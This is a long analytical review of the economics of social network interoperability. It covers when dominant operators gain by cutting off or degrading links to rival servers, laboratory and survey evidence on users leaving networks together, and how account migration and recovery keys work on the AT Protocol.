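Interoperability can change how much an operator is willing to do for its most popular users. *From Centrality Discounts to Centrality Premia* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) models two equal companies that know who is connected to whom and can charge each user a different price. Users can use both services, and they benefit more from a service when more of their contacts use it. Interoperability lets a fraction of that benefit carry over to the other service.

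When two competing services have little interoperability, a company that wins a well-connected user makes its own service more attractive to that user's contacts and its competitor's service less attractive. Both companies therefore offer such users discounts. As interoperability increases, winning a well-connected user does less to win their contacts. That user also gets more out of either service, because all their contacts are within reach, and will pay more for it. Discounts turn into surcharges when the degree of interoperability exceeds the degree to which the two services can replace each other, both measured from 0 to 1.

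In one example, a central user has eight contacts who are connected only to that user. The companies' cost of serving any user is 1 per unit of use, and the degree of substitution between their services is 0.5.

| Degree of interoperability | Price for the central user | Price for each contact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 2.29 | 1.82 |

When interoperability is 0.2, the companies serve the central user at a loss. At 0.8, they charge that user more than anyone else, but the extra contact makes up for the higher price, so the user is no worse off. When all users are equally well connected, greater interoperability raises prices and both companies' profits. These users do best with full interoperability if the services are quite different, and with none if the services are close substitutes.

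Social networks seldom charge their users, though a company could favour some users by showing them fewer adverts or paying them to post. The model also has no dominant operator and takes everyone's contacts as given, so it cannot explain why a large company stays large. Its reasoning is still relevant to Clark and colleagues' condition that the operator must value keeping a user. Interoperability makes a threat to leave easier to carry out, but it can also make the operator care less about the threat. If a popular writer moves to another server, people on the company's server can still read the writer's posts, so the company loses less.

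## Why a small outside share makes cutting off rivals cheap

Someone who moves their account to a new host keeps their contacts only as long as the dominant operator continues to exchange posts with that host, which the protocols do not require. How much the operator loses by cutting off other hosts depends mainly on how many people use them.

Suppose a network's value to a user is proportional to the number of people they can reach, and the operator hosts a share s of all users. If the operator cuts off other servers, each of its users loses a fraction 1 − s of their reach, and each outside user loses a fraction s.

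| Operator's share (s) | Loss for each of its users | Loss for each outsider | Outsider's loss compared with insider's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Equal |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 4 times |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 19 times |
| 98.5% | 1.5% | 98.5% | About 66 times |

The possibility of a cut-off can keep users in place. If a rival provider's features are again worth 1.2 times the old one's and the moving cost is 0.1, a user gains 0.1 by moving as long as everyone stays connected. But if only 1.5 per cent of users are outside, and the user could not return after a cut-off, a 9 per cent chance of a cut-off makes staying the better choice. With 20 per cent outside, it takes a 13 per cent chance. With half of all users outside, moving is no worse than staying, however likely the cut-off is.

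The figure of 66 compares individuals, so it is of little use for comparing the two sides as wholes. In the network of 100 people, 90 users lose 10 contacts each and 10 users lose 90 each, so both sides lose 900 in total. *Mergers in Network Industries* (Ennis, 2003) shows that two networks of any size gain equally from a connection when value is proportional to reach. The smaller network gains more if each extra contact matters less than the one before. For example, if reaching n people is worth the square root of n, a cut-off makes the company's users lose 46 in total and the volunteers' users lose 68. Ennis expects the smaller side to pay half the difference, here 11, to keep the connection. This fits how internet carriers behave, since the largest carriers exchange traffic with each other free of charge and bill the smaller ones.

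Nobody in Ennis's model can change networks. An operator is more tempted to cut off rivals if doing so also helps it win users who would otherwise have gone to them.

### When degrading the connection pays

In 1998 two American companies, WorldCom and MCI, planned to merge. Each owned one of the four largest internet backbones, the long-distance networks that carry traffic between smaller internet providers. American and European regulators feared that the merged company would degrade its connections with the rest of the internet. Crémer, Rey and Tirole (1999), in *Connectivity in the Commercial Internet*, turned this fear into a model. (They had advised GTE, a competing backbone owner, on the merger.)

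Two companies start with existing customers who cannot leave, and they compete for new ones. A customer's benefit from the connections a company offers is

v × (the company's own customers + k × the other company's customers),

where v is the strength of the network effect and k is the quality of the link, from 0 for a cut-off to 1 for a perfect connection. Each company chooses a quality for its end of the link, and the lower choice prevails, so the company that wants the worse connection gets its way. The companies then decide how many new customers to take on, and prices adjust so that those customers are indifferent between the two.

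Lowering k makes both services less useful, so fewer people sign up to either. But the smaller company's service deteriorates more, because its customers depend more on the link, so new customers shift towards the larger company. The larger company gains from a worse link if this shift outweighs the loss of sign-ups.

If a good link costs nothing to provide, the larger company wants either a perfect link or none. Let B be the two companies' existing customers in total, D the difference between their customer numbers, and c the cost of connecting a new customer, with the number of potential new customers set to 1. The larger company prefers a cut-off when

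D > (1 − 2v) × [2(1 − c) + (3 − v)B] ÷ [3(1 − v)(3 − 2v)].

The model requires v to be below ½, because stronger network effects would tip the whole market to one company. With v = 0.25, c = 0.5 and B = 1, D must be above one third, which means that the larger company has more than two-thirds of existing customers. The formulas of Crémer and colleagues then give these results:

| Larger company's share of existing customers | New customers if connected (larger / smaller) | New customers after a cut-off (larger / smaller) |
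|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% / 33% | 30% / 20% |
| 67% | 33% / 33% | 33% / 17% |
| 90% | 33% / 33% | 45% / 5% |

The percentages are shares of all potential new customers, and the rest join neither company. If the larger company has 90 per cent of existing customers, it raises its profit on new ones by about four-fifths by cutting off its rival, although a quarter fewer people join overall.

The two-thirds threshold depends on the model's assumptions. It falls to 59 per cent if v is 0.4, because a stronger network effect makes size more of an advantage. It rises to 80 per cent if there are four times as many potential new customers as existing ones, because a company in a fast-growing market has more to lose by making the whole network less attractive. The calculation therefore suggests that a young open network is safer than a mature one with the same outside share.

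The assumption that existing customers cannot leave is doubtful for a network designed to let them leave. Under that assumption, the larger company can make their service worse without losing them. Yet easier switching could also hurt the smaller company. Crémer and colleagues point out that a larger rival can then easily win over the smaller company's customers after degrading the link. On a social network, a user outside the dominant operator who has lost 98.5 per cent of their reach has an obvious reason to move to it, and portable data would make moving easier.

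Second accounts have a similar drawback. In the models of migration, people who kept accounts on both services helped the newcomer grow, but they also reduce what the dominant company's users lose in a cut-off. If half the outsiders already have a second account with the dominant company, its users can still reach them there and lose only half as much. Crémer and colleagues find that a dominant company prefers to cut off the rival with which it shares the most customers. They also find that people who take a second contract after a cut-off mostly take it with the dominant company. In the 90 per cent example, a customer of the smaller company takes a second contract if connections matter to them about 2.5 times as much as to most people, while a customer of the dominant company does so only if they matter about 14 times as much.

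A company can also cut off rivals selectively. In another version of the model, a merged company has half of all existing customers and two rivals have a quarter each. Cutting off both rivals is not profitable. But if v is above one third, cutting off only one can leave that rival with no new customers. The rival that stays connected could pass along the other's traffic, but the merged company can discourage this by keeping its link to the connected rival too narrow for the extra load. If the outside users of a social network are spread over a hundred small servers, the operator's users would lose almost nothing if it blocked any one of those servers.

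### Rivals that stay connected to each other

Independent servers on an open protocol can keep exchanging posts with each other after the dominant operator cuts them off. Malueg and Schwartz (2006), in *Compatibility Incentives of a Large Network Facing Multiple Rivals*, find that when rivals stay connected in this way, a cut-off can tip the market away from the largest company, whatever its share. Several companies compete for customers within the rivals' joint network, so new customers expect it to grow faster than a network with a single owner. In the model, a company prefers a cut-off only if it has more than half of existing customers, and even then it may not.

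Instant messaging in the 2000s was somewhat similar. The internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton notes that AOL, the largest service, stayed closed to other services while Yahoo and Microsoft agreed to connect theirs. AOL was still the largest when he wrote, so the alliance had not quickly overturned its lead. The mechanism also depends on rivals wanting to expand, and a volunteer who runs a server for 200 friends may not want to take in 200,000 strangers.

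A smaller rival may be able to end a cut-off by lowering its price. Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington's *Avoiding market dominance* (2009) simulates two companies that repeatedly choose their prices and whether to make their products compatible. Companies of similar size choose compatibility. If one gets far enough ahead to refuse it, the other cuts its price until the gap closes and compatibility suits both again, provided network effects are not too strong. Social networks are mostly free, however, so a small server would have to compete through better moderation or fewer adverts instead of lower prices.

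These models differ on how large a company must be to gain from cutting off rivals and how long the cut-off would last, but none gives the largest company a stronger incentive to connect than its smaller rivals have. *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer's survey of the field, concludes that competing with incompatible products is often more profitable, especially for dominant firms, and that firms probably seek incompatibility too often.

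### Communities and sought-after accounts

Real users value some people more than others. Afuah (2013), in *Are Network Effects Really All About Size?*, argues that economists have focused too much on the number of users and too little on how those users are connected. Tight communities and very popular accounts affect whether an operator gains or loses by cutting off a rival.

Suppose a network has 1,000 people with ten contacts each. The operator hosts 985 of them, and the other 15 are members of a choir. If the singers' contacts were scattered at random, they would lose 98.5 per cent of them in a cut-off. But if six of each singer's ten contacts are fellow singers, they lose only 40 per cent and can carry on talking among themselves. The operator's users also lose less, an average of 0.6 per cent of their contacts instead of 1.5, because only 60 of their 9,850 ties cross the boundary.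 Having fewer ties to the operator's users therefore helps a close community survive a cut-off but makes it less able to deter one.

The singers keep 60 per cent of their contacts only if they all move together. A singer who moves alone and is then cut off from the operator's users has no contacts left, and if half the choir moves, each of them keeps about three contacts. Even the whole choir might prefer to stay. If the rival's features are worth 1.2 times as much as the operator's and the moving cost is 0.1, each singer would get 0.62 after moving and being cut off, compared with 1 for staying. The choir would gain by moving despite the cut-off only if the operator had made its service worse by more than 0.38.

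A few popular accounts can strengthen the outsiders' position. Suppose three of the 15 outsiders are news organisations that together provide 10 per cent of what the operator's users value, and everyone else contributes equally. In a cut-off, those users then lose about 11 per cent of that value, seven times as much as before. This gives the news organisations leverage that the choir lacks. But they also have a great deal to lose, because nearly all their readers are with the operator. The operator may therefore hope that the news organisations will open accounts with it. Their leverage is greatest if they insist on running their own servers.

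Networks seem to differ in how much they depend on particular people. *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (2019) compared Mastodon's follow network with Twitter's in 2011, when Twitter was about the same age, and found Mastodon's far more sensitive to the removal of users. The comparison does not show which side of a boundary the important accounts are on.

The fediverse provides direct evidence about who suffers from a cut-off. Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, studied 214 cut-offs in 2021 and 2022. They compared 661 accounts that had communicated with someone on the other server to similar accounts unaffected by any cut-off. Accounts on the blocked servers posted less afterwards, but accounts on the blocking servers did not, even though they had also lost people they used to talk to.

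We would expect this pattern if blocking does little harm to the server that blocks, but the comparison is between servers that block and servers that are blocked, not between large and small servers. Administrators choose whom to block, and they presumably avoid blocks that would upset their own users. Some blocks may even please those users, since a connection to a server full of spammers or harassers is worse than no connection. That is why small servers sometimes cut off a much larger one, as many did with the far-right network Gab and later with Meta's Threads.

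In *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion*, Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues (2026) show that blocking is lopsided. Of 5,413 Mastodon servers, about 932 issued blocks over a year and 4,848 received them. In their simulations, information spread more easily from the blocking servers to the others than the other way. The simulations assume that news needs more reinforcement to pass between the two groups than within them, so they are weaker evidence than the fall in posting that Colglazier and colleagues measured.

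### Degrading a connection without cutting it

An operator can get the benefits of a cut-off without announcing one. Crémer and colleagues expected a dominant backbone to avoid open refusals, which might bring in the competition authorities, and to prefer subtler methods, such as slow connections for customers who also used a rival. They note that a customer with a poor connection often cannot tell which company is at fault. Users have the same difficulty on a social network where replies already go missing for innocent reasons. If posts from a small server arrive an hour late, its users may well blame the volunteer who runs it.

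An hour's delay hardly matters for an essay, but it can make a conversation about a football match impossible. An operator can cause such delays just by not adding capacity as traffic grows.

A dominant operator can also keep the existing connection but exclude new features from it. Crémer and colleagues describe backbone providers that exchange ordinary traffic but refuse to cooperate on internet telephony or video calls. A social network's operator could do the same with group chats or live video.

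Spam filtering is harder to judge because every operator needs it. Colglazier and colleagues note that email filters often reject everything from a particular domain, and that fediverse servers can filter, limit or slow another server's messages without blocking it. An overcautious filter has much the same effect as one designed to shut out rivals. The operator also has little reason to correct the filter's mistakes, since its own users seldom notice when a message doesn't arrive.

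Default settings can isolate rivals almost as much as a block. Li and colleagues report that the connection between WhatsApp and other messaging apps, which began in Europe in late 2025, works only for WhatsApp users who opt in. Asking first protects people's privacy, but few users change a default. If an operator hosted 98.5 per cent of a network and a tenth of its users opted in, an outsider could reach about 11 per cent of the network, even though the operator could truthfully say that it was open to everyone.

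When one Mastodon server fully cuts off another, the software deletes the follows between them, and lifting the block later does not restore those follows. Quieter measures avoid this loss. An operator that slows a rival's posts, for example, can return to normal the next day.

### Costs that do not shrink with the outside share

The fewer people there are outside the operator's service, the fewer people its users lose contact with when it cuts off rivals, until the loss is too small to matter. An operator with 98.5 per cent of users will therefore refrain from cutting them off only if doing so would harm it in some other way.

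The law can limit an operator's power to cut off rivals. Regulators allowed WorldCom and MCI to merge only after the companies had sold about half of their internet assets. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) lists later interventions, including a 2004 European order that made Microsoft disclose its protocols and the European right to export personal data. An export lets users take their posts with them, but it does not oblige the old operator to deliver new ones. The European duty to connect covers messaging services, so it would not stop the operator of an open social network from blocking a rival's server.

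A contract could fill that gap. In the model of Crémer and colleagues, a smaller company that can pay for a better link gets one, though still not as good as it would like. But both sides must be able to write down and check the contract's terms, and "good connectivity" is hard to define. Even written terms can be disputed, as the WorldCom case shows. MCI sold its internet business to Cable & Wireless and promised not to win back the customers for two years. In March 1999, Cable & Wireless sued, alleging that MCI WorldCom had broken the agreement. Most volunteers who run servers have no contract with the dominant operator and no money to offer it.

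An operator that charges other servers for access to its relay, or sells them moderation tools, may still have a reason to stay open, because it would lose that income by cutting them off. The income might come from a few large organisations, and then it would not depend on how many users are on other servers.

Reputation restrains the operator in a similar way. If 5 per cent of its users joined because the network was open and would quit over a broken promise, the operator loses them by cutting off rivals, whether the outside share is 10 per cent or 1. Those users are also the most likely to have moved to an independent server already, and the operator can't lose users who have already left. Quiet degradation weakens this restraint further, because nobody can say exactly when the operator broke its promise.

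Public data limits the harm to outsiders. If they can still read posts on the operator's server after a cut-off, they lose only the ability to be read and answered there. If this ability is worth as much as reading, an outsider in a network with 98.5 per cent of users on one server loses about 49 per cent of the value of their connections instead of 98.5 per cent. Journalists and researchers, who mostly read, would lose less, and people who came for conversation would lose more.

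An operator may find it increasingly difficult to close off its public data. Marro and Torr argue that AI agents can use any website a person can use, so they can now reach services that have no open interface. On WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, the best agents' success rate rose from 9 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in January 2026, compared with 78 per cent for people. An operator can still demand a login, limit how much each account reads, or sue under terms of service that forbid automated access. An agent can also copy an outsider's posts onto the operator's network, but only through an account on the operator's server, and the operator can close that account.

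## Experiments on leaving a network together

Experimenters have put people, mostly students playing for small sums, in the situations that the models of migration describe and recorded what they chose.

### Groups of four in the laboratory

The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan published the best-known of these experiments in 2009 as *The Quest for QWERTY*. The title refers to the claim that typists are stuck with an inferior keyboard layout because everyone else uses it. According to HKUST (2010), Hossain's university in Hong Kong, 80 participants in groups of four chose between two platforms over 15 rounds. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was available for the first five rounds.

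Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, had groups of four choose between two platforms. Each group had two people of each of two types, like buyers and sellers who can trade only if they go to the same market. In one version, everyone earned 9 points a round if all four used the better platform and 7 if all four used the worse one. Anyone alone on either platform earned 1, so a person who left the worse platform while the other three stayed would drop from 7 points to 1.

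Hossain and Morgan's participants handled this easily. All 60 of the markets they played tipped to a single platform, and never to the worse one. Even when the better platform arrived late and charged a higher fee, it had 90 per cent of participants after four rounds. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of getting stuck lies "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace".

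Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with 108 business students in Norway, using the original program and forbidding communication. The students earned about 196 kroner each for 75 minutes. With the original payoffs, nearly all of them reached the better platform. Heggedal and Helland then raised one payoff from 8 points to 19, the amount a seller earned by staying on the worse platform with both buyers when the other seller left. Coordination broke down, even though the change did not alter anyone's best response to the others' choices and standard theory therefore predicts no effect. The table gives the average share of choices that went to the better platform in the last ten rounds, when participants had the most experience.

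| Platform with the early monopoly | Original payoffs | One payoff raised |
|---|---|---|
| Worse platform, higher fee | 93% | 24% |
| Worse platform, lower fee | 98% | 33% |
| Better platform | 99% | 51% |

Each figure averages only four or five groups, but the gap between the two columns is far too large to be due to chance. An earlier experiment by Hossain and colleagues found a milder failure, with 50 to 60 per cent on the better platform. In that experiment the worse platform was the safer choice for someone unsure what the others would do, whereas Heggedal and Helland found that groups failed even when the better platform was safer.

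After allowing for other influences, Heggedal and Helland estimate that the early monopoly, which started people on the worse platform, also made them about 10 percentage points less likely to choose the better one, though they are less sure of this for the original payoffs. Members of the failing groups kept switching rather than settling on the worse platform. They changed platform between rounds 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent in the successful groups. Heggedal and Helland attribute this to people repeating whatever has paid well before, so that an occasional 19 points was enough to draw them back.

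Something similar could happen on a social network when people compete for attention. If a football commentator's rivals all leave for another service, she has their readers to herself until the readers leave as well. Two friends who use a network to keep in touch don't compete like this, so the result is more relevant to popular accounts than to ordinary ones.

### Who is willing to go first

In those games everyone knew which platform was better for everyone. Farrell and Saloner's model is about people who don't know what others want, and Heggedal, Helland and Joslin (2016) tested it in *Should I Stay or Should I Go? Bandwagons in the Lab*. Students in Oslo played 1,913 games in pairs, never with the same partner twice, and earned about 36 dollars each. At the start of a game each student privately received a random number from 0 to 10, which showed how much they liked a new platform. The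 payoffs were:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both stay | 7 |
| You stay, your partner moves | 5 |
| Both move | Your number + 2 |
| You move alone | Your number (or half of it, in a harsher version) |

Either student could move in the first stage, but could not move back. A student who waited then saw whether the partner had moved and could follow.

A student with the number 4 would prefer that both stayed, which pays 7 instead of 6. But if the partner has already left, following pays 6 and staying pays 5. Students in this middle range, who should follow but not lead, followed about nine times in ten when the partner left, and fewer than one in ten moved when the partner stayed. Keen users can therefore lead reluctant ones to follow, as Farrell and Saloner predicted.

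Students were less good at going first. In the milder version, a student with the number 8 earns 10 if both move and 8 by moving alone, so going first is better than staying whatever the partner does. In the harsher version, moving alone earns only 4. The model predicts that nearly all students with high numbers would go first in both versions, but 92 per cent did in the milder one and 71 per cent in the harsher one. Fear of ending up alone held back students whose partners would very probably have followed.

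Communication helped in one session, where 20 students could send each other a non-binding message about their plans before choosing. Pairs who sent the same message earned 95 per cent of the maximum, compared with 89 per cent for similar pairs who could not communicate. A single session is weak evidence, but users of a social network can freely announce their plans, usually on the service they mean to leave. Heggedal, Helland and Joslin also calculated that paying people to go first, or compensating those whom nobody followed, would raise the players' earnings by less than one unit for each unit of subsidy.

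They contrast their result with an earlier experiment in which players were unsure how good the new option was, rather than unsure about each other's tastes. The first mover had much less influence in that experiment. People considering joining a new social network are usually unsure about both, so nine in ten is probably too high to expect from them.

### What students would pay for everyone to leave

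In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students about apps they actually used, rather than laboratory platforms that exist only for an hour. The main results come from a summer 2023 survey of 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

The researchers asked each student how much money they would need to give up the app for four weeks. A computer would then draw an offer at random, and a student chosen for the study would receive that offer only if it was at least as much as they had asked for. Students therefore had no reason to exaggerate, since a student who asked for too much could miss an offer they would have liked. The researchers then asked about a larger experiment, to take place if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up. The average answers were:

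| What would happen | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only this student leaves | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| This student leaves after the researchers have offered the others money to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participating students leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found that 60 per cent of students who used TikTok and 46 per cent of those who used Instagram would pay something for themselves and everyone around them to leave together. The reason they most often gave for staying was the fear of missing out. Students who did not use the apps were even keener to see them go. Users of map apps, when asked the same questions, on average wanted to keep them, so the method doesn't automatically produce negative answers.

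The middle row of the table matters most to anyone planning a mass departure. Even with the other students leaving, these students needed almost 40 dollars on average to leave too, and about 70 per cent of them needed some payment. In the models of migration, by contrast, users gain by following once enough of their contacts have gone. A student who had agreed to leave with the others would be tempted to go back the next day. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore warn that helping people to coordinate might not be enough to free them. The students would also need some way to hold each other to the agreement.

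A departure that reached beyond one university might be more stable. Instagram users estimated that 60 per cent of their mutual friends on the app were fellow students, so about 40 per cent would have stayed on Instagram if only the university's students had left.

The amounts are uncertain. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users were willing to take part, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. No university came near the two-thirds target, so the joint departure never took place, though participants in the Instagram survey had put its chances at about 45 per cent. Bursztyn and colleagues admit that their instructions came close to deceiving people. When the researchers asked TikTok users directly whether they would prefer a world without the app, only 33 per cent said yes, far fewer than the 60 per cent who would pay. For Instagram, the direct question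 gave the higher figure, 57 per cent. It seems safe to say that a large minority of these users felt trapped, but not that most did.

### Where people would go if everyone left

A student who wants everyone off TikTok may not want to move to a rival. In January 2025, American TikTok users expected a national ban within days, which let Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) study the alternatives in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*. They asked 900 TikTok users aged 18 to 27 how much they would need to be paid to give up Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat for four weeks in each of three situations: TikTok stays, the participant alone leaves TikTok, or the ban removes everybody.

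All three alternatives gained more from the TikTok ban than from one person leaving alone. The share of people who valued Instagram more under the ban exceeded the share who valued it less by 25 percentage points. The margins for YouTube and Snapchat were about 16 points. Snapchat is the most revealing case because people use it mainly to message friends. On balance, people leaving TikTok alone had no more use for Snapchat than before, but it became a clear substitute if their friends were leaving too.

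Studies of individuals who give up an app therefore underestimate how attractive a rival would be in a mass departure. The same researchers offer a second, weaker piece of evidence. More than 800 undergraduates at the University of Chicago took up a challenge to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 minutes more on other social apps, whereas earlier studies of individuals had found between 1 and 4 minutes. But the challenge had no randomised control group, so some of the increase may have other causes. (Brazil's block of X in 2024 removed a whole country's users at once.)

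A rival also has to persuade people that others will join. Boudreau (2021), in *Promoting Platform Takeoff and Self-Fulfilling Expectations*, tested this during the launch of a real platform where students and graduates of an American university could design internet-connected products together. He randomly varied the wording of email invitations to 16,349 people, about 5 per cent of whom joined. Some invitations included a forecast that 2,500, 10,000 or 25,000 users would join that year, all figures the platform's developers considered possible, while others included no forecast.

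On average, including a forecast reduced sign-ups by about a fifth. The forecast of 2,500 caused this drop, since people who read it joined less often than people who read no forecast. Larger forecasts attracted more people than small ones, but Boudreau could not distinguish their effect from that of giving no forecast. Forecasts made no detectable difference once the number of existing users given in the invitations passed 1,000, though he chose that cut-off partly by looking at the results.

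The organisers of a departure may therefore do harm by announcing a modest target. However, Boudreau's invitees had no old network to leave, and people with more to lose might pay closer attention to the numbers.

### Why groups succeed in the laboratory and users stay on TikTok

The participants in Hossain and Morgan's groups of four could see in a table that one platform paid 9 and the other 7. They had ten rounds to coordinate, so if a move failed, they lost a few points and could try again. None of them had years of posts on the old platform. Heggedal and Helland's results suggest that these favourable conditions matter, because coordination collapsed once staying behind sometimes paid well. The pairs in Oslo hesitated more when moving alone risked a larger loss and could not be undone.

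Group size may also affect whether people leave together. A member of a group of four has to guess what three others will do, while a TikTok user has to guess what hundreds will do, and they may not agree on what would be better. None of these experiments compares small groups with large ones, so they don't test this.

The experiments probably differ most in what people want after they move. In the laboratory, a group that reached the better platform had no reason to leave it, whereas many of the students on TikTok would have wanted to return. Their problem resembles that of fishermen who would all benefit if everyone caught less, but would each rather keep fishing.

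Bursztyn and colleagues measured what the students wanted. The students had not tried to leave and failed, and nobody had offered them a way to act on their wish. When somebody organised the challenge in Chicago, about 11 per cent of the undergraduates joined. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) examines academics' actual move from Twitter to Bluesky.

### Portable accounts and an operator that responds

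On an open protocol, the experiments above are most relevant to users who would have to leave for an unconnected network, or who fear that the operator will cut off their new host. The operator in these experiments cannot do anything to keep its users, and no published experiment appears to give people portable accounts on an open social network. Research on people who change provider within a connected network is observational, including the work on Mastodon described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *how social media interoperability could restore user choice*.

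In the nearest experiment, *Lock-In Effects in Online Labor Markets* (2024), Ciotti, Hornuf and Stenzhorn recruited about 1,600 people who do small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk and had them work in a fictitious labour market with two platforms. Good ratings led to higher wages. One platform then introduced a fee, and workers could stay or switch to the other. Some could take their ratings with them, while others would have to start again without any.

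Workers with portable ratings switched significantly more often, and so avoided more of the higher fees. Portability also raised the wages of highly rated workers. Some workers left partly because they thought the fee was unfair, and workers put in less effort after a fee even if they had switched. This is good evidence that portability increases exit when people would otherwise lose their ratings by leaving. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of losing contacts, since the workers had none. It also cannot show whether a platform would have dropped a fee to keep its workers, because the experimenters set the fees.

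A laboratory experiment could test both points with groups of 21 people, one playing the operator and 20 playing users. Some users would start on an independent server that charges nothing. Each round would go as follows.

1. The operator decides whether to charge each of its users 1 point.
2. Users can complain, and the operator can withdraw the charge.
3. The operator decides whether to cut off the independent server.
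4. Users stay or move.

Users earn half a point for every person they can reach. The operator keeps any charge and, to represent advertising, also earns a tenth of a point for every person each of its users can reach.

The experiment would randomly assign groups to one of four conditions: users cannot leave; they can leave only for an unconnected network; they can leave and the operator must stay connected to them; or they can leave but the operator may cut them off. If the operator must stay connected, it should withdraw its charge, because users lose nothing by moving to avoid it. If it may cut them off, the result should depend on how many users start outside its service.

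| Users outside at the start | Operator's income from the charge | Advertising income lost in a cut-off | Others who must move before a user gains by following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 19 | 1.9 | 8 |
| 8 of 20 | 12 | 9.6 | 1 |

If no one leaves, an operator that cuts off the independent server and imposes the charge gains 17.1 points when one user is outside, but only 2.4 when eight are. With eight outside, a single departure would also give all the others a reason to follow. Real participants might instead be afraid to leave first, as in Oslo, or punish an unfair operator at their own expense, as some of the workers did.

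The comparison with groups that cannot leave would measure discipline directly. If operators withdrew the charge after complaints in 30 per cent of those groups and in 70 per cent of the groups with a connected exit, the 40-point difference would be due to the possibility of leaving, because the groups were assigned at random. The experiment could also test the claim in *Taking Voice Seriously* that a difficult exit can leave people with less influence than no exit.

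An experiment on leaving a network together would be expensive because members of a group influence one another, so each group counts as one observation. Four conditions, each with two starting positions and 20 groups, would take 3,360 people. Points also poorly represent the value people place on staying in touch with friends. Researchers could instead recruit existing clubs to use a small network on the AT Protocol for a few months, let only some of the clubs move their accounts, and pay the main server's operators according to how many users they keep. Even then, the operators would have only a few months' pay at stake, whereas a company may accept losses for years to protect its position.

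## What the protocols let users and rival servers take over

In the Mechanical Turk experiment, the researchers designed the market so that workers kept their ratings when they switched. On a real network, a user can keep an account when switching only if the old host releases it or the user can leave without the host's help.

### Moving an account on the AT Protocol

Suppose Ana has an account on one of Bluesky's hosts and wants to move it to a small independent one. Bluesky's *Account Migration* describes how to do this when both hosts cooperate.

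1. Ana gets a token from her old host, signed with her account's key, which proves that the account is hers. She uses it to open an account on the new host under the same permanent identifier. This account is inactive for now, and the rest of the network still looks for her on the old host.
2. She downloads her repository, a signed file that contains her posts, likes and follows, and uploads it to the new host. She then copies her pictures and videos one at a time, followed by her private settings.
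3. The old host emails her a code. Once she enters it, the old host signs a new entry for the identity directory, naming the new host and its keys. The new host checks the entry and sends it to the directory.
4. She activates the account on the new host and deactivates the old one.

Ana can abandon the move without harm at any point before the directory entry changes. The standard host software accepts only 1,000 media files a day from one internet address, so someone with 5,000 pictures needs five days unless the new host lifts the limit. Her followers don't have to do anything.

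Ana's private messages stay behind in a separate service that Bluesky runs. If her username is ana.bsky.social, she could lose that too, because Bluesky owns the domain and, as Lemmer-Webber points out, could give the name to somebody else. People who use their own domain avoid this.

Until September 2025, people who left Bluesky's hosts could not come back. *Migrating PDS Account with `goat`*, a guide by the Bluesky engineer Bryan Newbold, gives a practical reason: importing a very large account could make a server hang and disrupt everyone else on it. Bluesky now lets former users return, though it warns that any move is "a potentially destructive operation". This makes leaving less risky, because users can go back if Bluesky later cuts off their new host. But Bluesky could withdraw permission to return.

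### What a recovery key changes

Ana's old host had to sign twice during the move, which it could do because it held her keys. Each account has two kinds of key. The host uses a signing key to sign everything the user posts, so that others can check where it came from. A rotation key authorises changes to the account's directory entry, including which host it names. An account can have up to five rotation keys, ranked by priority. PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025) gives the holder of a higher-priority key 72 hours to cancel a change made with a lower-priority one.

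By default, the host holds the only rotation key. Bluesky's guide to account recovery explains how users can add a higher-priority key of their own, using a command-line tool and a code that the host emails to them. Because they need that code, users have to add the key while the host is still willing to cooperate.

| Situation | Identity and followers | Old posts |
|---|---|---|
| The host cooperates | Ana keeps them | Ana keeps them |
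| The host refuses, and Ana has a recovery key | Ana keeps them | Ana keeps whatever she can find a copy of |
| The host refuses, and Ana has no recovery key | Ana has to start again | Others can still copy the public ones while the host is online |

With a recovery key, Ana signs the new directory entry herself. The entry names the new host and adds a temporary signing key, which she uses to prove the account is hers. She then imports her data from a backup and removes the old host's rotation key. The old host can't reverse any of this, because her key outranks its own.

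If she has no backup and nobody else has a copy, she keeps her identifier and followers but loses her posts and the list of people she follows, which is part of her own data. People who don't use command-line tools can make backups and do this kind of recovery through a web page with retrobailey's PDS MOOver.

A hostile host could also act first. Every directory entry contains the account's full list of rotation keys, so the host could sign a new entry that leaves out Ana's key. She could use her key to cancel that entry within 72 hours, but if she didn't notice in time, she would lose the account.

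Without a recovery key, Ana can't authorise a move. The directory's operator can't do it for her, because it has no key to her account either. kevinak.se's *Who Actually Owns Your ATProto Identity?* (2026) points out that the host can still post in her name. Users can get stuck even when no one is hostile. nora.codes' *I Was Right About ATProto Key Management* describes how its writer recovered an account only because Newbold happened to see a post about it on the forum Hacker News.

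Very few people have a recovery key. Rob (2025), in *Rotation Key Census, December 2025*, examined about 4.1 million recently active accounts. On Bluesky's hosts, 157 of 4,093,781 accounts had a key of their own, or about one in 26,000. On other hosts with more than one user, 262 of 10,986 accounts did, or 2.4 per cent. A further 997 people had a host to themselves and so probably controlled its key. Most of the users best protected against Bluesky had therefore already left its hosts. These figures overstate how many people could leave a hostile host, because some will have lost their key or made no backup.

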